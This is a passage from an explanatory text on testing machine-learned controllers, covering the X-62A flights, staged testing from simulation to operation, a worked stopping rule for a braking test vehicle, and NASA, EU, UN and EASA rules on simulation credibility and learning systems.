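The F-15's network adjusted a few dozen weights around a conventional controller, but on the X-62A, policies trained by machine learning in simulation flew the aircraft themselves. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses as a flying test bed. The flights began in December 2022 under Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

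DARPA and the Air Force reported in 2024 that the X-62A team had made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights. Early flights differed somewhat from the simulations, and engineers revised the software on the ground between flights. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and ending with nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet. Safety pilots on board could switch off the learned policy, and DARPA says they did not need to during the dogfights. Automatic monitors also return control to the pilot when the aircraft exceeds set limits.

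The result is an impressive demonstration of transfer from simulation, but weak evidence of reliability. Even if all 21 flights had used identical software and none had needed a takeover, the true takeover rate could be as high as 13% per flight at 95% confidence. In fact, the software kept changing. The dogfights also did not test adaptation to a damaged aircraft. In May and June 2025, Saab and the software company Helsing flew a learned agent on a Gripen E fighter in three flights, again with a pilot on board.

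### Stages between simulation and operation

The F-15 programme followed a common sequence, which engineers usually divide into four stages. NASA's fact sheet on the project lists tests on a ground bench, then flights in a limited range of conditions with simulated failures.

| Stage | What is real | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The controller's code | Programming mistakes, wrong units, bad responses to unusual inputs | Delays and limits of the hardware |
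| Hardware in the loop | The control computer and often sensors and actuators | Late brakes, lost motion, rate limits, slow computation | Wrong models of air or road, interference from equipment not on the bench |
| Restricted trials with a fallback controller | The whole machine, in chosen conditions | Wrong friction or aerodynamics, vibration, noise, unexpected human reactions | Rare conditions and combinations |
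| Wider operation under monitoring | The machine and its surroundings | Wear, rare combinations, changes nobody planned | Whatever has not happened yet |

The wingtip experiment on the X-15 shows the limits of bench testing. Even a perfect copy of the control system could not show interference from a motor that nobody had connected to it. Before the braking vehicle ever moved, a bench test with real brakes would reveal a 0.2 s delay, but it would not measure how slippery the road is.

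### A stopping rule for the braking vehicle

Before a restricted trial, testers need to decide what will make them stop it. During the X-15's last flight, ground control received erratic data, altitude and speed readings that disagreed with radar, and reports of warning lights and disengaged dampers. The dampers disengaged about a minute and a half before the spin, but controllers kept telling Adams that he was looking good. Barshi and colleagues judge that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if controllers had aborted the mission in response to those signs.

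For the vehicle, testers can replace the wall with a line on the ground and put a soft barrier 15 m behind it. A separate brake computer applies full braking if the vehicle crosses the line. Even at 10 m/s on a wet road, with brakes that respond 0.2 s late, the vehicle stops within 14.7 m, just short of the barrier. On ice it would need 53 m, so this track is too short for ice tests. The brake computer must not use the controller's friction estimate, since a wrong estimate is one of the faults it has to guard against.

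The trials start on a dry road at 2 m/s and increase the speed in steps of 1 m/s. Suppose the trials stop if the braking distance exceeds the simulator's prediction by more than 0.3 m. The table shows the speed at which each of two errors would exceed this limit.

| Speed | Predicted stopping distance | Extra distance with a 0.2 s delay | Extra distance if friction is 0.7, not 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
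| 2 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.40 m | 0.04 m |
| 5 m/s | 1.59 m | 1.00 m | 0.23 m |
| 6 m/s | 2.29 m | 1.20 m | 0.33 m |
| 10 m/s | 6.37 m | 2.00 m | 0.91 m |

The delay breaks the rule in the first run, at little more than walking pace. The friction error goes undetected until 6 m/s because its effect grows with the square of the speed. A tester who jumped from 5 to 10 m/s would find it only when the vehicle overshot by almost a metre. The two errors also grow in different ways, so measurements from several speeds help tell a wrong parameter from a missing mechanism.

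A complete rule for this trial might have four parts:

1. Stop the run and apply the fallback if the vehicle crosses the line or two sensors disagree without explanation.
2. Stop the series if the stopping distance exceeds the prediction by more than 0.3 m, even if the vehicle stopped well before the line.
3. Wet the road during the approach only after the dry series is complete, again starting at low speed.
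4. Move to wider operation only after 59 wet runs in a row without a crossing, drawn at random from the conditions planned for that stage.

The last figure gives an upper bound of 5% on the crossing rate, at 95% confidence. If the engineers change the controller after a crossing, the count starts again at zero because they are testing a different controller. They must not restart the count if the controller is unchanged, because with enough attempts a series without crossings can occur by chance.

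### What official texts ask of simulation

NASA developed its general standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in response to the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. The agency issued the first version in 2008 and revision B in 2024. The standard covers how far decision-makers can rely on a simulation's results. Under it, people who present those results should report the uncertainty in them and any use of the model outside its limits.

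The 2008 version graded evidence on a scale from 0 to 4. For validation, level 1 meant that the simulation agreed with simple reference cases, level 2 with experiments on parts of the problem, level 3 with experiments on the problem of interest, and level 4 with real-world data. A simulator of the braking vehicle would be at about level 2 if its brake model matched bench tests, and at level 3 if its simulated stops matched stops on a test track. A high grade based on tests on dry asphalt would still be little evidence that the simulator is accurate on ice.

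European Union rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, let manufacturers use virtual tests as part of their evidence if they demonstrate that the simulation is credible. The assessment, which follows United Nations guidelines on testing automated driving, covers five properties:

- capability, or what the simulation can represent and with what risks
- accuracy, or how well it reproduces measured data
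- correctness of its data and algorithms
- usability, including the training that its users need
- fitness for the intended vehicle and driving conditions

UN Regulation No. 171, on systems that assist a driver who remains responsible, contains a similar assessment. Leaving out the brake delay would be a failure of capability, which is different from accuracy because a simulator without the delay can match every measured stop in a data set if all the stops began at the same speed.

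### Controllers that go on learning after approval

The NASA standard covers the simulation, so it does not determine whether a controller may change after the tests. Vehicle approval rules handle change mainly through software versions. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to identify the software relevant to an approval and to assess whether an update affects an approved system. That procedure suits a company that retrains a policy at its own site before releasing it. A car that retrains itself on the road produces a new version with every update, and nobody assesses that version before the car drives with it.

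In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. The guidance covers models that are frozen by the time of approval and excludes systems that learn in operation. It also excludes reinforcement learning altogether, so a policy trained that way falls outside the guidance even if its weights are frozen. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for formal specifications on trustworthy AI, for consultation.

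A controller that infers friction with frozen weights is easier to fit into such a framework than one that retrains, because the approved software stays the same. Its behaviour still depends on its recent observations, as the MH-96's did. The MH-96 also set its gain by a fixed rule, and engineers could have tested the same version for years without exposing it to three minutes of electrical noise.
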